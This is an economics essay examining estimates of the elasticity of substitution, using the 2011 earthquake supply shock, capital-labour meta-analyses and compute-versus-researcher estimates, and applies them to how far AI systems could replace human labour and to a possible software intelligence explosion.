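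The economists compared the subsidiaries, month by month, with other multinationals, weighted to match them in size and industry. Monthly production figures did not exist for most firms, so they used exports to Canada and Mexico instead, assuming that each firm exports a constant fraction of what it makes. Car plants do publish monthly production, and those figures roughly agreed with the export data. In May, production at Japanese-owned car plants in North America was 59% below trend, while exports by all the Japanese subsidiaries were down 53%.

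At the worst point, the average subsidiary imported about $4 million less in parts and materials a month than usual, a drop of about half. Output fell almost immediately, and roughly one-for-one with imports.

The withdrawal formula works for any input, so we can use it to see what this implies about σ. Imported inputs from all countries made up 35% of the subsidiaries' costs. If a firm loses half of an input with that share and its other inputs stay the same, output falls by 22% under Cobb-Douglas, 26% at σ = 0.5, 37% at σ = 0.2 and 50% under Leontief. The actual fall was 53%, close to the Leontief figure.

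However, a one-for-one fall does not prove that σ is near zero. A firm that could shrink all its inputs together would also halve its output after losing half its imports, whatever the elasticity. Boehm and colleagues checked employment and payroll at the subsidiaries and found no significant change. Japanese carmakers announced they would lay nobody off and use the stoppages to train staff. The workers were available, but they could not make up for the missing parts. But the subsidiaries also bought less from suppliers outside Japan, so some of their other inputs shrank too.

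To allow for this, Boehm and colleagues also estimated production functions for 550 firms, using the inputs each firm had in the six months before and after the disaster. For the Japanese subsidiaries, the elasticity between Japanese materials and other materials was 0.2, and the elasticity between materials as a whole and the firm's own capital and labour was only 0.03. This second estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.67) and rises to 0.24 when larger firms are given more weight. In the published version, Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019) describe the relationship between imported and domestic inputs as close to Leontief.

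Some of this rigidity may be specific to firms that depend on specialised parts. The subsidiaries bought 86% of their imported inputs from within their own corporate groups, and such parts rarely have close substitutes. The elasticity between Japanese and other materials was 0.62 for other multinationals and 0.42 for non-multinationals, both still well below 1.

A single missing part could also have distorted the results. If a car needs all its parts, a shortage of one can stop production while the total value of imports barely falls, so production will look less flexible than it is. To check for this, Boehm and colleagues looked for abnormal changes in the mix of products that the subsidiaries imported from Japan, and found no large jump after the earthquake.

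The subsidiaries also cut their orders from suppliers that the earthquake had not hit, because they could not use other inputs without the Japanese ones. Total American manufacturing output fell by about one percentage point. A loss of workers in one industry could spread through supply chains in the same way, so the missing workers' share of costs would understate the damage.

### What everyday price changes show

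Changes in input prices provide a longer record than disasters do. With σ below 1, an input that becomes more expensive takes a larger share of its buyers' spending. Atalay (2017), in *How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?*, looked for this pattern in data on 30 American industries from 1997 to 2013. When lumber became more expensive relative to other inputs, for example, furniture makers spent a larger share of their input budget on it.

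The relationship also gives a number for σ:

percentage change in an input's spending share = (1 − σ) × percentage change in its relative price

Across four of the industries, a 10% rise in the relative price of the most important input came with a rise of about 8.5% in its share of spending, which implies an elasticity of 0.15.

Changes in productivity can affect prices and purchases at the same time, which may bias this estimate. Atalay therefore used changes in military spending, which raise the prices of some industries' products by increasing demand for them. This gave estimates of −0.13 and −0.11. A negative elasticity would mean something was wrong with his model, but with standard errors of about 0.2, the true value could easily be zero or slightly positive. The upper end of the 90% confidence interval was about 0.2, and Atalay used 0.1 in the rest of his analysis.

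Using a value like this instead of the conventional 1 can overturn a conclusion. Atalay found that shocks to particular industries accounted for 83% of the fluctuations in total American output when he used his preferred elasticities, but 21% when he set every elasticity to 1.

Using data up to 2024, Gosselin estimates a separate elasticity for each of 66 American industries, by comparing how an industry's spending on its various inputs changes within the same year. A single elasticity for all industries comes out at 0.29. The separate estimates are below 1 in 62 industries, with a median of about 0.42, and eight of them are zero. Several of the industries that an AI population would need are on the rigid side:

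| Industry | Elasticity between its purchased inputs |
|---|---|
| Mining, except oil and gas | 0.21 |
| Utilities | 0.25 |
| Computer and electronic products | 0.37 |
| Machinery | 0.42 |
| Construction | 0.46 |

*Estimates by Gosselin.*

Estimates for individual industries are less certain than the overall range. Gosselin puts the elasticity for petroleum and coal products at zero, but notes that the estimate in another recent study was 1.08, the highest among the 32 industries in that study. The two studies differ much less on the single elasticity for all industries, which is 0.22 in the other study.

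Gosselin also finds that domestic and imported versions of the same good substitute for each other fairly well, with an elasticity of about 1.45. Replacing the supplier of a good is easier than doing without the good. A robot that can do a missing worker's task is like a new supplier of the same good, while the low elasticities apply to tasks that no robot can do.

Small errors in σ matter when it is near zero. After Russia invaded Ukraine, economists disagreed about how much an end to Russian energy imports would damage the German economy. As Gosselin recounts, their forecasts depended almost entirely on the elasticity between Russian energy and other inputs, and small differences in the value they chose had large effects on the predicted loss of GDP. The withdrawal formula is similarly sensitive. In a hypothetical case where an input makes up 2% of costs and 30% of it disappears, output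 falls by 0.7% under Cobb-Douglas, 4% at σ = 0.1, 14% at σ = 0.05 and 30% under Leontief. Atalay's standard errors are several times larger than the gap between 0.05 and 0.1, so estimates like his are too imprecise to settle such a dispute.

### How time and stocks change the result

The withdrawal formula assumes that firms have no time to automate. With time, they would hand more tasks to machines as the remaining workers' wages rose. In the example with σ = 0.5, losing 99.9% of workers would make labour a million times more expensive relative to machines, so firms would want almost any machine that could do a human task, even badly.

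Suppose such machines exist for every human task but cost 100 times as much as the people did. If everyone left, output would at first drop to zero. The author calculates that if the economy then managed to move enough of its machines to the human tasks, output would recover to about 50% of its original level under Leontief, 73% at σ = 0.3 and 83% at σ = 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of combined inputs) between then and 2023. The figure relies on an unusual source, ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms had automated and when.

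Firms also find new suppliers, which Boehm and colleagues give as one reason that elasticities are larger after a permanent shock than after a temporary one. The subsidiaries probably could not change their supply chains in the months after the earthquake. Even in a longer disruption, the low estimates would apply until firms had rebuilt their supply chains.

A year or two may not be long enough for substitution to become much easier. When Atalay measured changes over two years instead of one, the elasticity between purchased inputs rose only somewhat, and the elasticity between purchased inputs and a firm's own capital and labour fell somewhat. His one-year estimates of the second elasticity, 0.84 and 0.88, are far above the 0.03 that Boehm and colleagues found over six months, which is consistent with production becoming more flexible over time. But his standard errors are about 0.4, and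 he studied industries rather than firms, so the gap may have other causes.

Firms can use their stocks of materials until they have adjusted. The Japanese subsidiaries held a little over three weeks' supply on average, and non-multinational firms a little over a month's. Container ships take several weeks to cross the Pacific, so goods already at sea delayed the shortage further, and American imports from Japan did not drop sharply until April.

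Some products of labour, such as spare parts, can be stored, and how much a stock of them helps after people leave depends on σ. Suppose that everyone leaves an economy in which labour earns 1% of income, and that 25 days' worth of everything people used to make is in storage. If the machines use the stock at a tenth of the normal rate, it lasts 250 days. Output is then 92% of normal at σ = 0.5 and 61% at σ = 0.3, but only 10% under Leontief. Rationing therefore does not raise total output under Leontief, since 250 days at 10% yield the same total as 25 days at full output. At higher elasticities, it keeps output higher for longer, giving the machines time in which they could take over human tasks.

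Many human tasks, however, produce nothing that can be stored. For example, a stock of spare transformers is useless from the first breakdown if machines cannot find the fault in the power grid and install a replacement.

### How far a shortage of parts resembles a loss of people

A purchased input is the product of many tasks, so the elasticity between inputs is a reasonable stand-in for the elasticity between tasks. Most estimates for inputs lie between zero and Gosselin's median of about 0.42. At these elasticities, an economy that paid 1% of its income to workers and lost 99.9% of them would keep between 0.1% and 3% of its output until it had time to adjust.

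This may be too pessimistic, because workers are more adaptable than parts such as gearboxes, which fit only one kind of car. Workers can learn another job, work longer hours or supervise more machines. The shortage after the earthquake was also brief. Firms that expected deliveries to resume within months had little reason to redesign their products or build new factories, but they would have a strong reason to do so if they lost workers permanently.

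Other differences make the comparison too optimistic. The subsidiaries lost about half their imports, far less than 99.9%. People also repaired Japan's ports and factories while the rest of the world economy kept running. If people disappeared everywhere, the machines would have to carry out the recovery themselves.

The fall in output during the 2020 lockdowns is weak evidence of what would happen if people stopped working altogether. The lockdowns kept people away from workplaces more than they stopped them from working. About a third of the American workforce switched to working online, and government spending supported output.

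These estimates show how production responds when materials run short, but none of them directly measures substitution between machines and workers. Boehm and colleagues and Atalay assume that a firm's own capital and labour combine in Cobb-Douglas form, and Gosselin's model does not include capital. A separate literature covers how well machines can make up for missing workers, mostly by measuring the capital-labour elasticity over longer periods.

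## Choosing a value: what estimates of the elasticity measure

Thousands of published estimates of the capital-labour elasticity vary widely. After allowing for known biases, most of the evidence supports a value between 0.3 and 0.7. The task elasticity, which the zero-human and minimum-workforce tests require, is probably lower. A reasonable central value for it is 0.3, but there is little evidence against values closer to zero.

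### How economists estimate the elasticity

Economists usually estimate the elasticity by observing how firms change their mix of machines and workers when wages change relative to the cost of using a machine.

New technology makes the elasticity hard to measure. Suppose that relative wages rise by 10% and machines per worker rise by 8%. The elasticity could be 0.8, or it could be 0.3 if better machines came onto the market and firms would have increased machines per worker by 5% even at the old wages. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that economists cannot distinguish between such explanations using only data over time on output, inputs and marginal products (what one more unit of each input adds to output). Economists therefore either assume something about how technology changed, for example that it favoured machines at a constant rate, or look for differences in wages that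 are unrelated to technology.

The choice of equation also matters. Some studies compare output per worker with wages, while others compare output per machine with the cost of using one. In the CES model, output per worker follows this rule:

% change in output per worker = σ × (% change in wages) + (1 − σ) × (% change in workers' efficiency)

Suppose a new technology makes every worker 10% more efficient and wages rise by 10% as a result. Output per worker also rises by 10%, whatever the elasticity is, and a researcher who leaves out the efficiency term will conclude that it is 1. This may be why studies that use wages report elasticities about twice as high, on average, as studies that use the cost of machines.

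### What 121 studies imply together

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 published studies, which span six decades and more than 100 countries. The average is 0.9 if each study counts equally, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1 that most macroeconomic models assume for convenience. They argue that this average is far too high.

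Much of the problem is publication bias. A researcher who finds a negative elasticity knows that something has gone wrong and will probably try another method. An estimate that is too high by the same amount looks plausible, so it gets published. If this happens often, imprecise studies will report higher elasticities than precise ones. To test for the pattern, Gechert and colleagues fitted a straight line to the data:

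reported elasticity = 0.49 + 0.88 × standard error

The standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is. On this line, a study with a standard error of 0.1 would typically report an elasticity of about 0.58, and one with a standard error of 0.5 would report about 0.93. A study with a standard error of zero would report 0.49, so correcting for publication bias roughly halves the average.

The distribution of the results also looks suspicious. Near the conventional threshold for statistical significance, 30 estimates fall just above and only 9 just below. By one method, positive elasticities are six times more likely to be published than negative ones.

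The link between larger errors and larger elasticities could have an innocent explanation, since some research methods might produce both. Gechert and colleagues tested this by using only the part of the imprecision that comes from small samples, and the corrected average fell further, to about 0.28. Four methods that do not assume a straight-line relationship gave averages between 0.43 and 0.55. The conclusion that the raw average is too high therefore looks secure.

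Gechert and colleagues prefer a figure of 0.3, and moving from 0.5 to 0.3 takes more judgement. They give more weight to studies that compare industries rather than countries, and to studies that use information on the cost of machines as well as on wages. They concede that the definition of best practice is subjective, but say these two preferences are enough to produce 0.3. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.6. The peer-reviewed version (Gechert and colleagues, 2022) gives the same central estimate.

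A reader who rejects both preferences should use 0.5, which is still far from the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. Reported elasticities have been rising, but only by about 0.004 a year. Gechert and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, the Cobb-Douglas value would not fit the evidence for about 175 years.

### Factories in high-wage and low-wage areas

*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) avoids the problem of changing technology by comparing American factories in the same year, using a census of more than 180,000 of them. Workers with similar education and experience earn more in some areas than in others, while machines cost about the same across the country. If wages are 10% higher in one area and the elasticity is 0.4, factories there should spend about 6% less on machines relative to their wage bill.

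Wage differences between areas persist, with a correlation of 0.93 between local wages in 1990 and 2000. Factories have therefore had time to adapt to local wages, so comparing factories across areas shows their long-run response.

High-wage areas might also have better workers or different technology, which would push the estimate towards 1. To check, Oberfield and Raval used wage differences with causes outside manufacturing. People accept lower pay in places with a pleasant climate, for example, and growth in other local industries forces factories to pay more. These comparisons gave elasticities of about 0.3 to 0.6, close to the 0.3 to 0.5 they found within factories without such corrections.

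The elasticity for manufacturing as a whole is higher, at 0.5 to 0.7. When wages rise, factories that use a lot of labour have to raise their prices more than highly automated ones do, and customers switch to the automated factories' products. In the simplest version of the model:

sector elasticity = (1 − χ) × (elasticity within factories) + χ × (response of factory size to costs)

The index χ measures how much factories differ in their reliance on machines. It is 0 if they are all alike and 1 if some use only machines and the rest use only workers. In American industries it averages about 0.1. With the 1987 estimates of 0.43 for the elasticity within factories and 2.9 for the size response, the formula gives 0.68 by the author's calculation, which matches Oberfield and Raval's average for industries that year. When they allow for factories opening and closing as wages change, their range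 for the whole sector is, on average, 0.35 to 0.65.

An AI population would benefit from this switching only if it could choose between suppliers. A few firms dominate each step of chip-making, so there may be few alternatives. If so, the elasticity within factories, 0.3 to 0.5, is the better guide.

Other recent work gives similar numbers. Jones and Tonetti report that Alwyn Young, in a 2025 manuscript, estimated a capital-labour elasticity of about 0.4 to 0.5, using data on American industries and treating purchased inputs as a separate factor of production. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020), an international comparison, gives estimates of 0.41 to 0.75, with 0.41 in its preferred version. It also puts the elasticity between energy and other inputs at 0.27 to 0.44, so an AI population short of electricity could not easily make up for the shortage with more machines.

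### Why some estimates are above 1

In 2014, Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated an elasticity of 1.25 by comparing countries in which the price of machinery and other investment goods had fallen at different rates. They wanted to explain why labour's share of income had fallen in so many countries, and cheaper machines can explain it only if σ is above 1. Thomas Piketty attributed the fall to the accumulation of capital, an explanation that also requires an elasticity above 1, and estimated 1.3 to 1.6.

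The comparison between countries is a weak point because differences in efficiency, prices and wages between countries tend to go together. Gechert and colleagues find that studies comparing industries report elasticities about 0.2 lower than studies comparing countries, other things being equal. They also cite Glover and Short, who attribute Karabarbounis and Neiman's high estimate to biases in the method behind it.

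A falling labour share does not require an elasticity above 1. Firms may have automated more tasks or moved labour-intensive work abroad, which reduces the demand for workers at any given wage. Oberfield and Raval calculate that such shifts in demand lowered labour's share in American manufacturing by 20 percentage points between 1970 and 2010. Wages rose relative to the cost of machines over the same period, which raises labour's share when the elasticity is below 1, but not by enough to offset the shifts. Their explanation also fits the timing, because labour's share fell faster after 2000 while the effect of relative prices hardly changed.

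### From machines and workers to tasks

None of these studies measures the task elasticity. The capital-labour elasticity also reflects the shift of tasks from people to machines, so Jones and Tonetti treat it as an upper bound on the task elasticity. They choose a task elasticity of 0.3, citing Gechert and colleagues, Oberfield and Raval, and Young.

Their model also shows how large the gap could be. If people are equally productive at every task, the model implies:

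capital-labour elasticity = task elasticity + a/s_K

Here s_K is the share of income that goes to machines, and *a* is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that firms automate when relative wages rise by 1%. This formula and the figures that follow from it are the author's own.

Suppose that the capital-labour elasticity is 0.6 and that machines receive 35% of income, their average share in American business. The task elasticity is then 0.3 if a 10% rise in relative wages leads firms to automate about 1% of the tasks that people still do, and zero if it leads them to automate about 2%. Nobody knows this response well enough to tell the two cases apart, so the upper-bound argument is much more useful for ruling out high values of the task elasticity than low ones.

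Even an estimate above 1 would not refute a task elasticity of 0.3. Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate of 1.25 would be consistent with 0.3 if firms automated about 3.3% of the remaining human tasks for every 10% rise in relative wages. That is a strong response, but it requires no change in how well one task can substitute for another.

Automation widens the gap only when firms undertake it because wages have risen. If firms would have automated a task anyway, a careful study counts the automation as technical change and excludes it from the elasticity. Young's data contain signs of such automation. He finds that the productivity of capital as a whole has been falling, even though computers have improved so much. Jones and Tonetti confirm the result and estimate a fall of 1% a year in American business since 1950. They attribute the fall to automation, which spreads a given stock of machines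 over more tasks and leaves fewer machines for each.

The comparison between factories captures only part of the response to wages. It captures factories in high-wage areas installing machines that already exist, but it misses the effect of new inventions, which are usually available to factories everywhere. Oberfield and Raval show that if higher wages also led to inventions that favour machines, the elasticity would be higher than their estimate but still below 1.

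Firms take time to buy machines, so a study that covers too short a period can underestimate the capital-labour elasticity. The estimate may even fall below the task elasticity, in which case it is not an upper bound. Gechert and colleagues find that estimates that explicitly describe the short run are about 0.4 lower. When Oberfield and Raval followed individual factories over time, they found an elasticity of 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run.

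Gechert and colleagues conclude that the best estimate of the capital-labour elasticity is 0.3. If they are right, the task elasticity can be at most 0.3 under this argument. Jones and Tonetti's choice is below the estimates of Young and of Oberfield and Raval but not below that of Gechert and colleagues, which is a good reason to repeat any calculation with lower values.

### The falling income share of computers

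Jones and Tonetti also argue that the history of computing is what we would expect if the elasticity were below 1. The share of American business income paid to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s. Since 2000 it has fallen to 3.0%, even though computers have spread everywhere and a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Computing became so cheap that spending on it shrank relative to the rest of the economy.

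The fall in computers' share of income does not alone point to an elasticity like 0.3. Suppose the price of computing has fallen tenfold since 2000 relative to other inputs, and computers still do the same tasks. By the author's calculation, an elasticity of 0.3 would then have reduced their share from 4.3% to about 0.9%. A fall to 3.0% implies an elasticity of 0.84, or 0.92 if the price had fallen a hundredfold.

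Computers have taken on many more tasks since 2000, which must have raised their share of income. With an elasticity of 0.3 and a tenfold fall in price, these new tasks would need to have more than tripled the share for it to end up at 3.0%. That is possible, but we have no independent measure of how many tasks computers took over, so the same figures fit either an elasticity of 0.3 with many new tasks or an elasticity of 0.8 with few.

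The evidence that the elasticity is below 1 is stronger than the evidence for any particular value. If new tasks were pushing the share up and it fell anyway, then falling prices must have been pushing it down, which happens only when the elasticity is below 1. The late 1990s do not contradict this, even though prices were falling then too, because firms may have been finding new uses for computers faster than the price fell.

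But the choice of starting point exaggerates the decline. The 4.3% dates from the peak of the dot-com boom, when firms may have bought more computers than they needed. Measured from the earlier 3.7%, the fall is about a fifth instead of almost a third. The data also cover equipment but not software, so if firms moved some of their spending from hardware to software, computing's share would seem to fall further than it did. The figures come from a 2024 release by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, so they cannot show whether more recent spending on AI has reversed the trend.

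Computers are also only one kind of machine, so the elasticity between computing and everything else need not equal the elasticity between automated tasks and human ones. Much of everything else is other machinery, and computers may substitute for it more or less easily than they do for people.

### Remote work during the pandemic

Some writers have tried to estimate substitution between tasks directly. In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, Matthew Barnett considered what would happen if AI could do all the work that people can do remotely. He used a language model to classify tasks and found that about 34% of them could be done remotely. He then fitted a CES function to American data since 2008 on remote work, in-person work and output. The best fit was an elasticity of about 12.

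In Barnett's optimistic case, the elasticity is 10, and a thousandfold increase in the remote workforce would multiply output by 300. In his pessimistic case, the elasticity is 0.5, and the same increase would multiply output by only 1.5 to 3, depending on how many people could move from remote to in-person jobs.

The high estimate rests mainly on the switch to online work during the pandemic. But the jobs that moved online were the ones people could most easily do from home. An accountant working from home does the same task in a different place. The elasticity between remote and in-person tasks would have to measure whether more accounting could make up for less bricklaying, and the switch to online work provides little evidence about that. Government spending during the lockdowns also makes the economy look more flexible than it was.

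In the zero-human test, an elasticity of 10 implies that machines able to do only the remote 34% of tasks could still produce 89% of fully automated output after everyone had died, by one calculation. Yet nobody would be left to repair a power line or carry a replacement chip to a data centre. An elasticity of 10 therefore cannot describe how well remote work makes up for the absence of physical work, though it may describe how easily office workers switched to video calls.

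Barnett took the pessimistic figure of 0.5 from a study of monetary policy in developing countries, where it describes how readily households switch between food and other goods. That study assumed a range of about 0.34 to 0.6 without much evidence, and it did not concern production, so there is no particular reason to treat 0.5 as the lowest plausible elasticity between tasks. It is also unclear whether any single figure would still apply after a thousandfold increase in remote work.

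### What AI use at work can reveal

The Anthropic Economic Index tracks the kinds of tasks people use Anthropic's Claude models for. Data like these help economists estimate the automation share, because they show which tasks people hand over to AI. To estimate the elasticity between AI and human work, economists would also need to know how the mix of the two changes when AI becomes cheaper relative to wages.

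The problem that Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez identified is severe for AI, because its price and abilities usually change together. Suppose the price of AI halves and firms' spending on it rises by 20% relative to wages. Firms then use 2.4 times as much AI per worker, which looks like an elasticity of about 1.26. But if the new model can also do tasks the old one could not, some of that increase comes from a higher automation share, and the task elasticity could still be 0.3. A cleaner test would use a price cut on an existing model whose abilities stayed the same, with data on how firms then divided work between AI and people.

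Wages are an even less reliable guide. In a CES function with two inputs, more of one raises the marginal product of the other at any finite elasticity, so higher pay for people who direct AI systems as AI spreads would not show that AI and human labour are complements. Suppose σ is 2 and machines and workers start with equal shares of income. Doubling the number of machines raises wages by about 21% (author's calculation), yet labour's share of income falls from 50% to 41%. Only the change in labour's share shows whether σ is above or below 1, and only if the set of automated tasks has stayed the same.

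### Which estimate to use for each test

| Test | Elasticity to use | Reasonable values |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-human | Task elasticity near full automation | Any value up to 1 gives zero output until automation is complete |
| Minimum-workforce | Task elasticity | 0.1 to 0.5, with 0.3 as the central value |
| Withdrawal, in the first months | Short-run elasticity between inputs | 0 to about 0.4 |
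| Withdrawal of some workers, after several years | Capital-labour elasticity | 0.3 to 0.7 |

*The ranges are the author's judgement, based on the published estimates.*

The result of the zero-human test would change only if the task elasticity were above 1. The evidence that it is above 1 comes from comparisons between countries and from the pandemic, neither of which isolates the task elasticity.

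The minimum-workforce test, by contrast, is very sensitive to the choice. Suppose an economy once employed 100 million people, and abundant machines can now do 99% of tasks. To keep output at its original level, the economy needs about 600,000 people at a task elasticity of 0.1, 139,000 at 0.3 and 10,000 at 0.5. Mistakenly using 0.7, the top of Oberfield and Raval's range for the capital-labour elasticity, would give about 22 people. This is the most damaging way to confuse the two elasticities, because it makes an AI population look almost independent of human labour when it may still need tens or hundreds of thousands of workers.

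The capital-labour elasticity is a good guide to the effects of a withdrawal of labour lasting several years only if enough people remain to do the essential human tasks.

No one has measured any of these elasticities in an economy with almost no human labour. In American manufacturing, the sector that Oberfield and Raval studied, labour still received 55% of income in 2011, down from about 73% in 1970. Applying such estimates to the last 1% of human work assumes that machines can substitute for people just as easily when hardly anyone is still working.

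## Estimating how far compute can replace researchers

AI research is the one step in the AI supply chain for which economists have tried to estimate σ directly. Its two main inputs are researchers, who think of improvements, and computing power (compute), which they use to test them. If AI systems could do the thinking, a laboratory could multiply its workforce by running more copies. Some forecasters expect this to start a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whether that happens depends on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of compute. The first attempt to measure this produced two estimates of σ, one far above 1 and the other close to zero.

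### When more thinking is enough

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe progress in algorithms with one equation:

yearly improvement in algorithms = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute, L is the work of researchers and θ is a constant. F is a CES function that combines K and L into research effort. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. When it is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel.

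Now suppose that an AI can do everything a researcher does. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it, so L grows with A while K stays fixed. With γ for the weight on compute in F, growth becomes explosive under these conditions:

| Elasticity between compute and research work | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

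When σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, so growth could explode only if φ were above 1. A constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause the explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

An elasticity of exactly 1 removes the ceiling but does not guarantee an explosion. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give compute about two-thirds of the weight in research. In this Cobb-Douglas case, that weight cuts the return to extra thinking to about a third, which is too low for explosive growth.

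### Four laboratories and two elasticities

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. They assembled 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. They assumed AI did none of the research in this period.

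Their simpler version treats raw compute as the input. It gives a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments a laboratory can run, which is research compute divided by the compute used to train its models. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the Leontief case.

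The answer changes because compute has become cheaper while frontier experiments have become more expensive. For example, if the price of a calculation halves but the largest models come to need 20 times as many calculations, an experiment at full scale costs 10 times as much. Laboratories have been spending a growing share of their research budgets on compute. This implies that compute and researchers are substitutes if the input is measured in calculations, whose price has fallen, but complements if it is measured in frontier experiments, whose price has risen.

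| Data used | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different measure of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

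*Elasticities estimated by Whitfill and Wu, with standard errors in brackets.*

One of Whitfill and Wu's checks reverses their raw-compute result, although they describe the checks as giving qualitatively similar results. With a different measure of compute prices, the raw-compute estimate of σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes compute and researchers mild complements. The case for σ above 1 therefore depends on how one measures compute prices.

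The standard errors in the table also understate the uncertainty, because much of the data is guesswork. When Whitfill and Wu allow for this, the standard errors on the two main estimates grow to 0.66 and 0.42. The 95% ranges are then about 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and −0.9 to 0.7 for frontier experiments. These ranges don't overlap, so the choice of version affects the estimate more than measurement error does.

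### How much weight the estimates can bear

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that they have data on only four companies over a few years, that they cannot say which version is correct, and that they treat all researchers as equally good. Their roughest figure is research compute. A press report put OpenAI's research spending at a third of its training spending in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since a company can count an experimental run as training. Using the wrong ratio could distort both estimates if the true ratio changed over time, but not if it stayed constant.

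The fixed ratio is especially a problem for the frontier-experiments version because it makes the number of experiments constant by assumption, so σ is estimated only from changes in headcount. An estimate of −0.10 means in effect that, at a given scale of training, companies employed slightly more people when wages were high relative to compute prices. A boom that raised both pay and hiring would produce the same pattern, whatever the true elasticity.

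The same model gives a different estimate of σ if we use long-run trends. If the number of frontier experiments is constant, σ equals the growth rate of headcount divided by the growth rate of an experiment's price relative to wages. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading laboratories grows by a factor of two to three a year and training compute by a factor of four to five. Assuming that compute prices halve every two years and wages stay flat, we calculate that σ is between about 0.5 and 1.1. These inputs are rough and mostly cover recent years, but they suggest that the near-zero estimate is no more reliable than the high one.

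The elasticity may also have changed over the decade. The raw-compute estimate is 1.49 using only data from 2020 onwards, compared with 2.58 for the full period, but the errors are too large to show that it fell. If σ is above 1 now but drops below 1 as models grow, AI research could accelerate for a while and then stall.

### Epoch AI's case for a bottleneck

Before these estimates existed, the debate relied on evidence from other industries. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that a software-only explosion is unlikely. Of the software fields Epoch AI examined, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each three- to fourfold a year. That suggests experiments matter, but it does not show that thinking cannot replace them. Programming libraries and AI coding tools had also automated parts of research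 without dramatically accelerating progress, as one would expect if the remaining parts were a bottleneck.

For the elasticity of substitution, Epoch AI used Oberfield and Raval's early estimate of 0.7 for machines and labour in American manufacturing. It argued that with complements that strong, an explosion would stop before software had become even 10 times more efficient. AI companies would then have to do the physical work of obtaining more chips, which AI could speed up only if companies had deployed it throughout the chip industry, and probably in the industries that supply it.

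### What σ implies for the maximum speed

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He worked out how fast progress could become with unlimited thinking and no extra compute. He used ρ instead of σ, as much of this literature does. Since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, multiplying both sides by σ and rearranging gives:

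σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

His main example has ρ = −0.2, so σ is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. With α for the weight on compute, the pace of progress is:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If K and L both equal 1 today, the current pace is also 1. As L grows without limit, its term disappears, which leaves Y = α^(1/ρ). Davidson gives compute and thinking equal weight, so the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, and even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about 30 times faster.

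The limit depends on the weight on compute as well as the elasticity. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the limit at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to about 8.

| ρ | σ | Maximum speed, compute weight 1/2 | Maximum speed, compute weight 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.33 | 0.30 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 3 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 8 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
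| 0 | 1 | No limit | No limit |

*Speed of algorithmic progress relative to today, with unlimited thinking and fixed compute. The values for a weight of 1/2 follow Forethought, except the first row, which is the author's calculation, as is the last column.*

The limit can be a long way off. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, 10 times as much thinking makes progress 2.8 times faster, compared with 3.2 times under Cobb-Douglas. A thousandfold increase in thinking makes progress 10 times faster instead of 32, and a hundred-thousandfold increase makes it 20 times faster instead of 316 (author's calculations). Davidson concludes that an elasticity in this range would do little to slow an explosion in its early stages but could stop it later.

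### Davidson's reasons for a higher elasticity

The estimates from the wider economy that Davidson had seen range from a ρ of −1.2 to −0.15, or a σ of 0.45 to 0.87. He thinks σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, mainly because lower values imply speed limits he finds implausibly low. With abundant thinking, a laboratory could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of its software. A washing machine factory has far less room for such improvements. He considers a limit below 10 implausible, but he bases this judgement partly on conversations with researchers and allows that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

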